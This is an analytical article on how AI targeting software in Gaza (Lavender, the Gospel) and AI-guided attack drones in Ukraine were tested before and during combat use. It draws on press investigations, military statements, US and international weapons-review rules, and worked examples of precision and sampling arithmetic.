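# Ukraine and Gaza as testing grounds for AI targeting and autonomous drones

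## The criticism, and what testing a weapon before use means

The war in Ukraine since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 and Israel's war in Gaza since the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023 are among the first large wars in which armies have widely used artificial intelligence to find and strike targets. In Gaza, the Israeli military has used software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets. In Ukraine, both sides fly drones whose onboard software can recognise a vehicle or help with navigation. Critics call both wars laboratories because, they say, armies and companies are trying out weapons on people before anyone knows how well they work.

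In Israel's case, talk of testing predates the AI systems. In 2023, months before the Gaza war began, the journalist Antony Loewenstein published *The Palestine Laboratory*, a book about Israeli arms exports. Its thesis, as quoted in Leiden University's *Book Review*, is that Israel's arms industry has "equipment conveniently tested on occupied Palestinians, then marketed as 'battle-tested'". By April 2025 Loewenstein was applying the idea to AI and calling Gaza "an invaluable testing ground". *The Genocide Will Be Automated* (2024), from the Middle East research publisher MERIP, likewise treats the Gaza war as the latest stage in decades of weapons and surveillance testing by Israel's military.

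The Ukrainian government itself used the word "lab". *How Tech Giants Turned Ukraine Into an AI War Lab* (Bergengruen, 2024), a report for TIME magazine, quoted Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation: "Our big mission is to make Ukraine the world's tech R&D lab." Fedorov was courting investors and meant the word as praise.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, described "a trend of fielding undertested AI systems in the battlefield for target recommendations", citing Israel's military as their example. Their evidence is mostly press investigations, together with research showing that large language models handle Arabic poorly. It does not include Israeli test records, so "undertested" is an inference from reported failures.

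### Three complaints in one word

The criticism that Ukraine and Gaza are "laboratories" combines three complaints that need different evidence. The first is premature use, meaning that an army fields a system before anyone has tested it adequately, and this is the only complaint about testing. The second is that makers study the results of real strikes to improve their products. The third is that companies use a product's combat record to market it.

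Evidence for the other two is easy to find because the people involved volunteer it. Palantir, the American data-analytics company whose software helps Ukrainian commanders choose targets, told Bergengruen that its models improve with each strike. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is also an admission of learning in combat. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), a paper on how smaller wars feed arms races between great powers, lessons from Iranian-designed Shahed drones in Ukraine have gone into systems that later reached the Houthis and Hezbollah.

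As for marketing, an investor in Ukrainian startups told Bergengruen that visitors to a European defence conference ignored any product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it. Loewenstein's book reports that the Israeli company Elbit Systems advertised a drone with footage of a strike that an investigation later found had killed Palestinian civilians, including children. Similarly, MERIP reports that a month into the Gaza war, lawyers for the Israeli spyware firm NSO Group cited the fight against terrorism in a letter asking the US government to take the company off a blacklist.

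None of this shows that the products lacked testing. Arms makers have always learned from wars and boasted of them, and the label "combat-proven" can be true of a thoroughly tested missile or a shoddy one. The word "tested" causes confusion because it has two nearly opposite meanings here. When Loewenstein writes that Israel "tested" equipment on Palestinians, he means that Israel used it on them. An engineer who asks whether equipment was tested wants to know whether anyone measured its performance before it could hurt people.

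### Software that advises and weapons that attack

The systems at issue differ in how much they leave people to decide. A decision-support system is software that suggests targets or sorts intelligence, and people are meant to decide whether to strike. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

Press reports based on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers describe Lavender as decision-support software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants, while the Israeli military calls it a database for cross-checking intelligence. The military has publicly acknowledged the Gospel, decision-support software that proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Most of Ukraine's AI-guided drones have terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the drone through the last stretch of flight to a target a person has already chosen.

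Most of the best-known cases don't meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as routine in Ukraine. But it finds that no army has yet fielded a drone that carries out a whole mission by itself, though Russia is the closest. This matters for testing because the strictest rules apply to autonomous weapons.

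### How a weapon normally gets from workshop to front

Testing and evaluation means running planned trials, before and during service, to measure whether a weapon works as intended and how it fails. Trials differ from ordinary use because testers decide in advance what counts as a failure and record every run, including those that go badly.

The developer first tests the weapon against its specification under controlled conditions. Engineers might measure how often a drone's camera software keeps its lock on a moving truck from 500 metres. Next comes operational testing, in which ordinary users try the weapon under realistic conditions. A regular drone crew might fly it while tired and in bad light, against an opposing team that jams the signal and sets out decoys, with civilian vehicles on the same road. Engineers call what such trials establish verification and validation. Khlaaf and West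 define verification as showing that a system meets its safety specification. Validation means showing that it does its job in its real environment without unacceptable risk, which a verified system may still fail to do.

Some arithmetic shows why realism matters so much for software that picks out targets. Take an imaginary program that gives each truck a score and flags every truck above a set threshold as military. Suppose it catches 90 percent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. The number to watch is its precision, the share of flagged trucks that really are military. On a test range with 500 trucks of each kind, it flags 450 military trucks and 25 civilian ones:

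precision = 450 / (450 + 25) ≈ 95 percent

Now put the same program over a region with 10,000 trucks, of which 100 are military. It flags 90 military trucks and 495 civilian ones:

precision = 90 / (90 + 495) ≈ 15 percent

Most of the software's flags are now wrong because the mix of trucks has changed, even though the software and its error rates are the same. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which population the testers sampled and where they set the threshold. If an officer later lowers the threshold to get more targets, the old figure no longer describes the system in use.

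Before a state uses a new weapon, its lawyers also check whether international law permits the use, in what is called a legal weapons review. The review relies on the test results, since a lawyer can hardly judge whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them.

Testing continues after the army fields the weapon. Each time the developer changes the software, testers should repeat the old trials to check that the update has not broken anything. With conventional software they can often limit this retesting, because engineers can trace which functions a changed line of code affects.

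Systems that learn from data complicate nearly every step of this sequence. A training process adjusts millions of internal numbers until the outputs fit the examples, so nobody writes the rules line by line. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the consequences. Such systems are brittle, meaning that their performance can collapse when conditions differ from the training data, even in ways that a person would think irrelevant. A model trained on vehicles in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert. Testing can make things worse, because engineers who keep tuning a model until it does well at one test site may fit it to that site and weaken it elsewhere, including in terrain that its training data covered. Performance also drifts after fielding, and the decline may go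 unnoticed because people can only partly inspect how these models reach a result. Retraining can change behaviour anywhere in the system, so testers cannot limit their checks to a small section of code. A team that updates its model every few weeks would in principle need a fresh round of trials each time.

In other safety-critical fields, engineers agree on a tolerable failure rate and then test against it. Khlaaf and West give the example of Safety Integrity Levels, a scale for protective systems on which the lowest level allows failure in 1 to 10 percent of the cases where the system has to act, and the highest in no more than 0.01 percent. They argue that no legislature or international body has settled such a figure for AI in targeting. This weakens the charge of premature use, because critics and armies don't share a standard for adequate testing.

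### The rules, and whom they bind

The only treaty rule that directly addresses assessing a new weapon before use is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Ukraine and Russia are parties to the protocol, but Israel is not. The United States signed but never ratified it, and reviews new weapons under its own policy.

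Article 36 does not mention testing. It prescribes no procedure or standard of evidence and does not require governments to publish their conclusions, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a review took place, let alone what data the lawyers saw. It also does not settle whether targeting software is covered. A program that ranks suspects is not obviously a weapon, but an army that plans its strikes around the program has arguably adopted a new method of warfare.

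The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader and weaker. Endorsing states accept that they should test military AI rigorously, within well-defined uses and throughout its service life, and should check that systems which keep learning have not lost their safety features. Its description of AI includes software that generates recommendations, so it covers decision-support systems. Nearly sixty states had endorsed it by late 2024, including the United States, Ukraine and Israel, but not Russia. The declaration is not legally binding, and each government decides for itself what counts as rigorous testing and whether it has complied.

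The most detailed rule binds only the American military. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires both developer trials and realistic operational testing for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, that it stays within the time and area its commander intended or else breaks off or asks the operator, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and limited. Changes made after the first operational tests also need testing. The directive sets no pass mark, but it has a senior official oversee minimum standards for risk and reliability.

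Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected enemy countermeasures can require both approvals again. But the exemptions are wide. Semi-autonomous weapons, which would include a drone with terminal guidance only, are exempt from the senior review, as are certain supervised defences against incoming attacks. The Pentagon can also waive the review for "urgent military need". Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had ever been required to go through it. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, records a provision on notifying lawmakers of waivers of the review.

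The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack beforehand, which is the strict meaning of a human in the loop, and its approval procedure exists so that the Pentagon can field weapons that attack without case-by-case consent. People often credit it with that requirement anyway. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

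The directive barely addresses decision-support software, since it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Its testing requirements would probably not apply to an American counterpart of Lavender, although the Pentagon's general AI principles, adopted in 2020, call for testing all its AI. Researchers disagree about whether to close this gap by counting such software as a weapon. Khlaaf and West consider AI a support function, not a weapon, but want it to meet the same safety standards as other defence systems. Simmons-Edler and colleagues include software that only advises on lethal force, and list Lavender among AI-powered autonomous weapons. In CSIS's analysis, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande would extend the definition to software that directs other weapons if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, their definition would still exclude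 a program whose suggestions a person must approve.

On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, with the stated aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm. Gallego (2026) feared a revision that "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation", and asked specifically about targeting recommendations from decision-support software. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

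By then Hegseth had already shrunk the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks the results. In May 2025 he ordered its staff cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The director works independently of the Pentagon's weapons developers, oversees the standards for realistic trials under the directive, and judges whether the weapons on the office's list have met them. The directive requires the office's approval of test plans only for major acquisition programmes and others designated for its oversight, so a cheap drone can reach the troops without that approval.

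## Gaza: the reports on Lavender and The Gospel, and the Israeli military's answer

The Israeli military has published no test results for the software that helped it find targets in Gaza, and no treaty requires it to. Most of what outsiders know about the software's performance comes from Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His reports appeared in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet strongly opposed to the war, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The military rejects the reports' central claims.

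### From buildings to people

The first report, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, came out in November 2023 and drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. They described the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as software that sifts far more surveillance data than analysts could read and recommends sites to bomb. These sites included the homes of suspected members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. A person looked over each target before an attack but, according to one former officer, did not need to spend much time on it.

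Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet that the military had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that its new AI-based targeting unit produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. In November 2023 the military's spokesperson credited the Gospel with producing targets "at a fast pace". By the military's count, it struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, compared with at most 6,231 in the 51 days of the 2014 war. It is not publicly known how many of the 15,000 the Gospel proposed.

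After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that the Gospel's training data included examples of targets but not of things analysts had examined and rejected, because the military had discarded that intelligence. Such data gives software few examples of ordinary buildings that look suspicious. The institute's vice president hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

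Lavender flags people. In *‘Lavender’*, Abraham (2024) relied on six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that after October 7 the army decided it could bomb any member of Hamas's military wing at home, whatever his rank, whereas in earlier wars it had reserved such attacks for senior commanders. Lavender was meant to identify the junior members, whom Israel had not routinely tracked.

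According to these officers, developers trained the software on data about known militants. It then looked for the same traits in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the officers said, Lavender flagged as many as 37,000 people. In a 2021 book about a similar machine, a commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggested some useful traits, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

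A separate program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked flagged people and alerted an officer when one of them appeared to have entered his family's house. The officer then marked the house for bombing. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own authority because the number of attacks had fallen.

The officers said that the only human check on the identity of suspected junior militants was to confirm that the target was a man, often by listening to his voice. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and described himself as "a stamp of approval". But B. did not think the system reckless, and he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

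### A sample of several hundred names

Until about two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people whom the software had flagged. They found that it had correctly identified about 90 percent of them as affiliated with Hamas, and the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. From then on, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind a name.

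This is the only public measurement of Lavender's accuracy, and the military has not confirmed it. If it took place, somebody did estimate the software's precision before the army came to rely on it, contrary to the crudest version of the criticism. But a spot check during a bombing campaign is much less rigorous than planned trials. None of the officers described a pass mark set in advance, and the approval went ahead despite an error rate of one in ten.

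A sample of this size can still give a decent estimate. Suppose, for illustration, that staff checked 300 names and found 90 percent correct. The 95 percent margin of error, the usual allowance for the luck of the draw, is then:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

That is 3.4 percentage points either way, so the true precision would probably lie between 86.6 and 93.4 percent. A list of 37,000 names would then include roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people by mistake. It is not known how many of them the army attacked.

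The calculation works only if all 37,000 names came from the same process as the sample, and B.'s account suggests that they did not. On days without enough high-scoring targets, he said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. Pressure for more targets apparently came from the top of government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites a Yedioth Ahronoth newspaper report that when Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu was told two days into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, he asked why it had not struck 5,000.

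Suppose that 27,000 of the names came in at the original threshold, with 90 percent correct, and that a lower threshold added 10,000 more, with only 60 percent correct. Both the split and the 60 percent are invented for the example:

errors = 2,700 + 4,000 = 6,700

precision = 30,300 / 37,000 ≈ 82 percent

The 10,000 extra names contain more mistakes than the first 27,000. Only a fresh sample could have revealed this, and Abraham's sources mention none.

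The size of Lavender's list at its peak is another reason to doubt that 90 percent of it was accurate. Ninety percent of 37,000 is about 33,000 people, while +972 Magazine had earlier cited an Israeli estimate of some 30,000 Hamas members in all of Gaza. Islamic Jihad's fighters would raise that total, but unless the army defined militants loosely, Lavender would still have had to find most of those in the territory, including thousands whom Israel had never tracked.

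The definition of "affiliated with Hamas" may well have been loose. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so the phrase can describe a traffic policeman. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. Training on such people would make the software more likely to flag others with civilian patterns of communication. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification.

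A strike could also miss a militant whom Lavender had correctly identified. The army found people through their phones, and B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. The reported check did not cover who was holding the phone or whether the target was at home when the bomb fell, and Abraham reports several strikes on houses from which the target was absent. If the name, the phone and the man's presence were each right 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, a militant would be at home in only about 73 percent of strikes.

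### Who else was in the house

The sample check did not measure how many other people a strike would kill. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks officers could accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, whereas the army had previously accepted none for low-ranking targets. For some senior commanders, it accepted more than 100. B. recalled that the limit for a junior militant was 15 at first, then fell to five, which made attacks difficult when a whole family was at home, and then rose.

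Accounts published outside +972 give these figures some support. In one carried by the NZ Herald, the Israeli veterans' group Breaking the Silence, citing numerous soldiers' testimonies, put the limit at about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member. The New York Times reported 20. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the military, said that in 2014 the accepted figure was one civilian for a high-level militant. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how far the groups of sources overlap.

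Commanders set the limits, and a flawless Lavender would not have changed them. But applying the limits depended on software. Two people told the NZ Herald's source that the military estimated the number of civilians by combining image recognition on drone footage with phone signals. This method can easily miss a small child indoors or an adult whose phone has no power. Abraham's sources said automated counts of the people in a house were inaccurate, but gave no error rate.

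Three of the sources also said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually destroyed the whole house. The military says that it chooses munitions case by case and that the clear majority of those it uses are precision-guided.

### The military's answer

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave their fullest answer in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), published in June 2024 and last updated on October 19, 2026. They say it is "completely false" that the Gospel and Lavender select targets autonomously or that the military uses them to strike unlawfully. They describe both as aids for intelligence analysts, who have more data than anyone could sort by hand and face an enemy with tens of thousands of fighters hidden among civilians.

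The IDF says the Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests objects that may have a military use. It says an analyst must then independently examine the basis for each suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. According to the IDF, Lavender is not a list of people the army may attack, and a person's presence in it can never be the sole ground for targeting him.

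After an analyst identifies a target, an operational commander, not the analyst, weighs legal, humanitarian and military considerations and decides whether to strike. The IDF say their procedures require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for every strike and forbid approving strikes by category, which contradicts the reports of fixed limits on civilian casualties. They also say the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

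In a 2024 statement to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. An Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune (2025) quoted the military as saying that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped it minimise civilian casualties.

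Much of the military's answer concerns rules, while the officers described what happened in a few frantic weeks. A unit under pressure can reduce a required independent examination to 20 seconds, so the existence of the rule does not refute the officers. The military's denial that the systems are autonomous also only partly answers their charge, because Abraham's sources said that human approval had become a formality, not that the software struck anyone without it.

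The IDF's document contains assurances about accuracy but no figures, such as an error rate, and it describes no test of either system. To support the claim that the tools reduce mistakes, the military would have to compare analysts who use them with analysts who do not, and it has published no such comparison.

The military's denial about prediction is the hardest to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, an officer introduced as "Col. Yoav", who headed Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Abraham obtained footage and slides of the lecture, which the Israeli press had covered at the time. The colonel did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. He may have been describing an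 earlier system, because he said the software was first used in May 2021, while Abraham's sources said developers built Lavender for the current war. Even so, the unit had evidently built the kind of software that the military later denied using.

Both sides agree that the two systems exist and that a person is involved at some point between their output and a strike. They also agree that The Gospel proposes physical objects as targets and was first used in operations in 2021. Both accept that the law allows Israel to target members of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank.

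Outsiders cannot check the rest, including the sample, the thresholds and the time officers spent on each name. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a 2024 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, said that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without full access to the systems. It still said the evidence suggested that the military had used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

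### What has come out since

Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) warns that relying on the military's digital tools risks breaches of the laws of war. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Such legal analyses depend heavily on the officers' account, so they add more argument than new evidence of how the software performed.

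In April 2025, The New York Times reported, based on interviews with American and Israeli officials, that Israeli engineers had added AI to an audio tool in the first weeks of the war. The tool was about ten years old but had never been used in battle. The military used it to work out roughly where Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, was making his calls. Air strikes on that area on October 31, 2023 killed Biari and, according to the monitoring group Airwars, more than 125 civilians. If the officials are right, this case fits the complaint about premature use better than Lavender does, since the tool's first trial in combat led directly to a large strike. The deaths don't prove that the tool failed, because it gave only an approximate location and commanders chose to bomb on that basis.

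In September 2026 Abraham returned to the subject with the documentary *NAZA*, which he directed with Rachel Szor. The title is the military's Hebrew acronym for expected civilian deaths. Abraham and Szor (2026) wrote in *‘NAZA’* that they had interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the intended target turned out not to have been in the house. Some of the testimonies had already appeared in Abraham's articles, so the film is not a fully independent confirmation of them.

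The IDF replied that nobody could verify who the witnesses were or whether they had served. By October, the military was describing them as junior intelligence personnel whose testimony was uncorroborated, in a longer rebuttal summarised in i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026). In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, Ben Kimon (2026) reported that the military also denied letting AI select targets, approving strikes that risked 500 civilian deaths or ignoring the results of its strikes. The last denial matters for testing because one way to learn the software's real error rate is to compare the people killed in a strike with the people the software had flagged. The military has not published any such comparisons.

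The Guardian, which produced the film, stands by it. According to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026), the newspaper says that some of the witnesses took part in the final approval of strikes and that it checked their testimony against leaked classified documents. i24NEWS also reports that the military has not disclosed how often officers overrode the tools' recommendations. That figure would do much to settle the dispute over human review. If one name in ten was wrong, careful analysts should have rejected about one in ten. A rejection rate near zero would support the officers who described the review as a rubber stamp.

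In June 2026 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz described leaked military documents about Server in the Sky, software that runs aboard Hermes surveillance and strike drones. In a passage quoted by The Canary (2026), a British left-wing news site, Haaretz wrote that the algorithm automatically detects and classifies targets, then determines whether to track them or pass them on to a command centre, pilots or ground troops. Ynetnews' *The bots struck at dawn* describes a related Elbit Systems product, SkEye, which watches up to 80 square kilometres from a single drone and picks out events such as preparations for a missile launch. As described, both are decision-support systems, but they work while the aircraft is overhead, so an analyst can have much less time to question a classification than when working from a list of names compiled in advance.

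## Ukraine: AI-guided drones tried and revised at the front

Ukraine's government publishes far more about its AI-guided drones than Israel does about its targeting software, partly because it wants investors and foreign partners. But most of its figures are counts of companies, video frames and hits, and figures on mistakes are rare.

### What the software does

Many of Ukraine's attack drones are small quadcopters that a pilot flies by watching live video from the drone's camera. Their weak point is the radio link. Russian jammers drown out the signal, often within 200 to 300 metres of the target vehicle, and hills or buildings can also block it. In interviews for CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which describes the situation mostly as of 2024, front-line operators said cheap drones succeeded on only about 10 to 15 percent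 of missions.

*Smart weapons*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes three jobs that AI helps with. Navigation software compares the camera's view of the ground with stored maps, so the drone can work out where it is without satellite signals. Recognition software searches the video for enemy equipment and soldiers. Terminal guidance steers the drone on its final approach.

CSIS describes how terminal guidance works on the VGI-9, a widely used system. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the screen and switches on the lock. The software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it. The pilot can still nudge the drone towards thinner armour while the link holds, but if jamming cuts the link, the drone finishes the attack alone. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module that does a similar job for about $50 to $100.

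According to CSIS, this kind of guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. That estimate comes from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, not a controlled comparison, and a strike may count as a success if it hits a tank anywhere, not just at its weakest point. Still, the gain is large enough to explain the strong demand for the technology.

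When a drone has only terminal guidance, a person chooses the target, so the software cannot pick the wrong truck unless its lock slips. But a pilot who loses the link cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up alongside. Recognition software again raises the risk of flagging civilian objects as military. CSIS reports that ZIR, a Ukrainian add-on trained on publicly available data, can identify civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and infantry, and has a "precision of roughly 90 cm". That figure measures how close the drone lands to its aiming point. CSIS does not report what share of the objects ZIR flags as military are correctly identified.

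### What is common by late 2026, and what is still rare

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, a small fraction of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Terminal guidance has since become common. According to the website Trench Art, it came into large-scale use on short-range quadcopters in 2025 and on fixed-wing drones for mid-range strikes in 2026. The defence ministry said in August 2026 that more than 200 Ukrainian companies were involved in making AI-powered drones, according to LB.ua's *Ukrainian Defence Forces use more than 70 AI and computer vision systems* (2026). The ministry wants AI on every drone at the front. It has also said that successful AI-guided strikes have increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it did not give the number of strikes.

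Recognition software is also spreading, especially on drones that fly deep behind Russian lines. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that these drones can tell real equipment from decoys. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that they do this by comparing shape, surface texture and heat, and that Russian troops have begun painting zebra-like stripes on vehicles to confuse the software. Small swarms are also in use. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, describes drones that jointly determine which one attacks first and when.

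Russia is developing similar weapons. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with homing software. The developers say that operators choose its targets.

Documented cases of drones choosing and attacking targets with no person involved remain rare. There is only thin evidence for the suggestion in some 2026 coverage that the Hornet, an American-designed drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply convoys, attacks this way. Militarnyi's *American Hornet* relies on Russian analyses of debris and on press reports, while Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* makes only the more modest claim in its title. An unnamed source told the defence publisher Janes that most Ukrainian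 Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting, but a person could still have approved every target. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* that, according to a source close to Perennial Autonomy, the Hornet's manufacturer, the software on the company's smaller Bumblebee drone identifies targets and the operator chooses among them.

A drone that can recognise a truck, lock on to it and steer into it already has most of the parts of an autonomous weapon. It becomes one if it attacks without waiting for a person to confirm the target, and an outsider watching a strike video usually can't tell whether it waited.

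### How a product gets to the front

In July 2025 Brave1, the state-backed body that connects Ukrainian weapons developers with funding and military users, opened a scheme called "Test in Ukraine" to foreign companies. A manufacturer can come and run its own trials, or hand the product over, give online training and wait for a report. Artem Moroz of Brave1 told Reuters that the scheme shows companies "what is really working on the front line", but declined to give details of how it would operate, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Ukraine offers its front line as test bed for foreign weapons* (2025).

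Ukraine's Brave1 program had received 45 foreign applications by August 11, 2025, according to Kohanets (2025) in *Ukraine's Brave1 Program Attracts 45 Foreign Firms*. By May 2026, hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were running tests, some on the battlefield, according to a Business Insider report that Kohanets summarises in *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*.

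Trials under "Test in Ukraine" can take place away from combat. The first foreign participant, the German manufacturer Diehl, tried out a ground robot at a brigade's training ground, according to the official launch announcement, Digital State UA's *Ukraine Becomes Real-Time Lab for Global Military Innovation*. According to *Testing opportunities in Ukraine*, Innovation Agency Lithuania's guide for Lithuanian companies, Brave1 first assesses whether a product is suitable and then agrees the format and conditions with the manufacturer, before a trial in "real or near-real conditions". A separate state programme, Iron Range, offers military training grounds, an agreed method and an official expert report. Neither the guide nor the launch announcement gives a standard that a product must meet before soldiers take it into combat.

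The Lithuanian guide also lists a third route, which skips both programmes. A manufacturer deals directly with a military unit, the unit puts the product into active service, and the manufacturer uses the unit's feedback to improve it. The guide recommends this for working products and advanced prototypes. A prototype's first operational test could therefore also be its first use in combat.

Ukraine came closest to a planned trial of AI guidance in the second half of 2026. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, the defence ministry describes the first large test of automatic guidance under a single scenario with clear criteria. Seven manufacturers took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each team had up to three attempts and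 needed two hits to pass. Six passed, and the ministry recommended their products for purchase.

This was a real test, with a pass mark fixed in advance and one manufacturer that failed. But three attempts are very few. If a drone hits with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of passing = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

A drone that hits 80 percent of the time passes about 90 percent of the time, but one that misses half its targets still has an even chance of passing. Six passes out of seven suggest that most of the systems hit more often than they miss, at least in that scenario.

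The scenario is the bigger limitation. The ministry describes one target and mentions no jamming, decoys or civilian vehicles. A drone with only one vehicle to find cannot choose the wrong one, so the trial measured how well the drones hit a target but not how well they distinguish a target from other objects. That is arguably the right test for pure terminal guidance, but it is not enough for software that proposes or picks targets.

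### Imported drones that struggled

Several Western manufacturers' drones have performed poorly in Ukraine. The American company Skydio designed its X2 reconnaissance drone, which used fixed radio frequencies, around US military requirements from the early 2010s, when the Pentagon was planning for places like Iraq and Afghanistan and expected little jamming. Skydio's staff told CSIS that Russian jamming in Ukraine cut the drone's communications and range and damaged the company's reputation. They made more than 30 visits to Ukraine between 2022 and 2024, which helped the company develop a successor that copes better with jamming. Kohanets reports that the British startup Occam Industries arrived with European-made drones that had performed well in early tests but suited the front poorly. It now puts its software on Ukrainian-made drones.

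*NATO Commander Urges More Arms Makers To Test Their Weapons in Ukraine* quotes General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, as saying that the few Western companies that had tried their products in Ukraine had either learned a lot or "decided to go home".

The performance of the HX-2, an attack drone from the German company Helsing, is more disputed. Early in 2026 the newspaper Die Welt quoted Ukrainian soldiers who said that during trial deployments in 2025 many of the drones were unfit to fly or crashed soon after take-off, and that few hit their targets. Helsing rejected the reports and called the first results "encouraging". A DW reporter then watched a crew use the drone near Pokrovsk (*AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line*, 2026). The motor failed at the first launch. On the second attempt the drone took off, but clouds made navigation difficult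 and the crew aborted the mission. It hit a truck on a later flight, when the reporter was not present.

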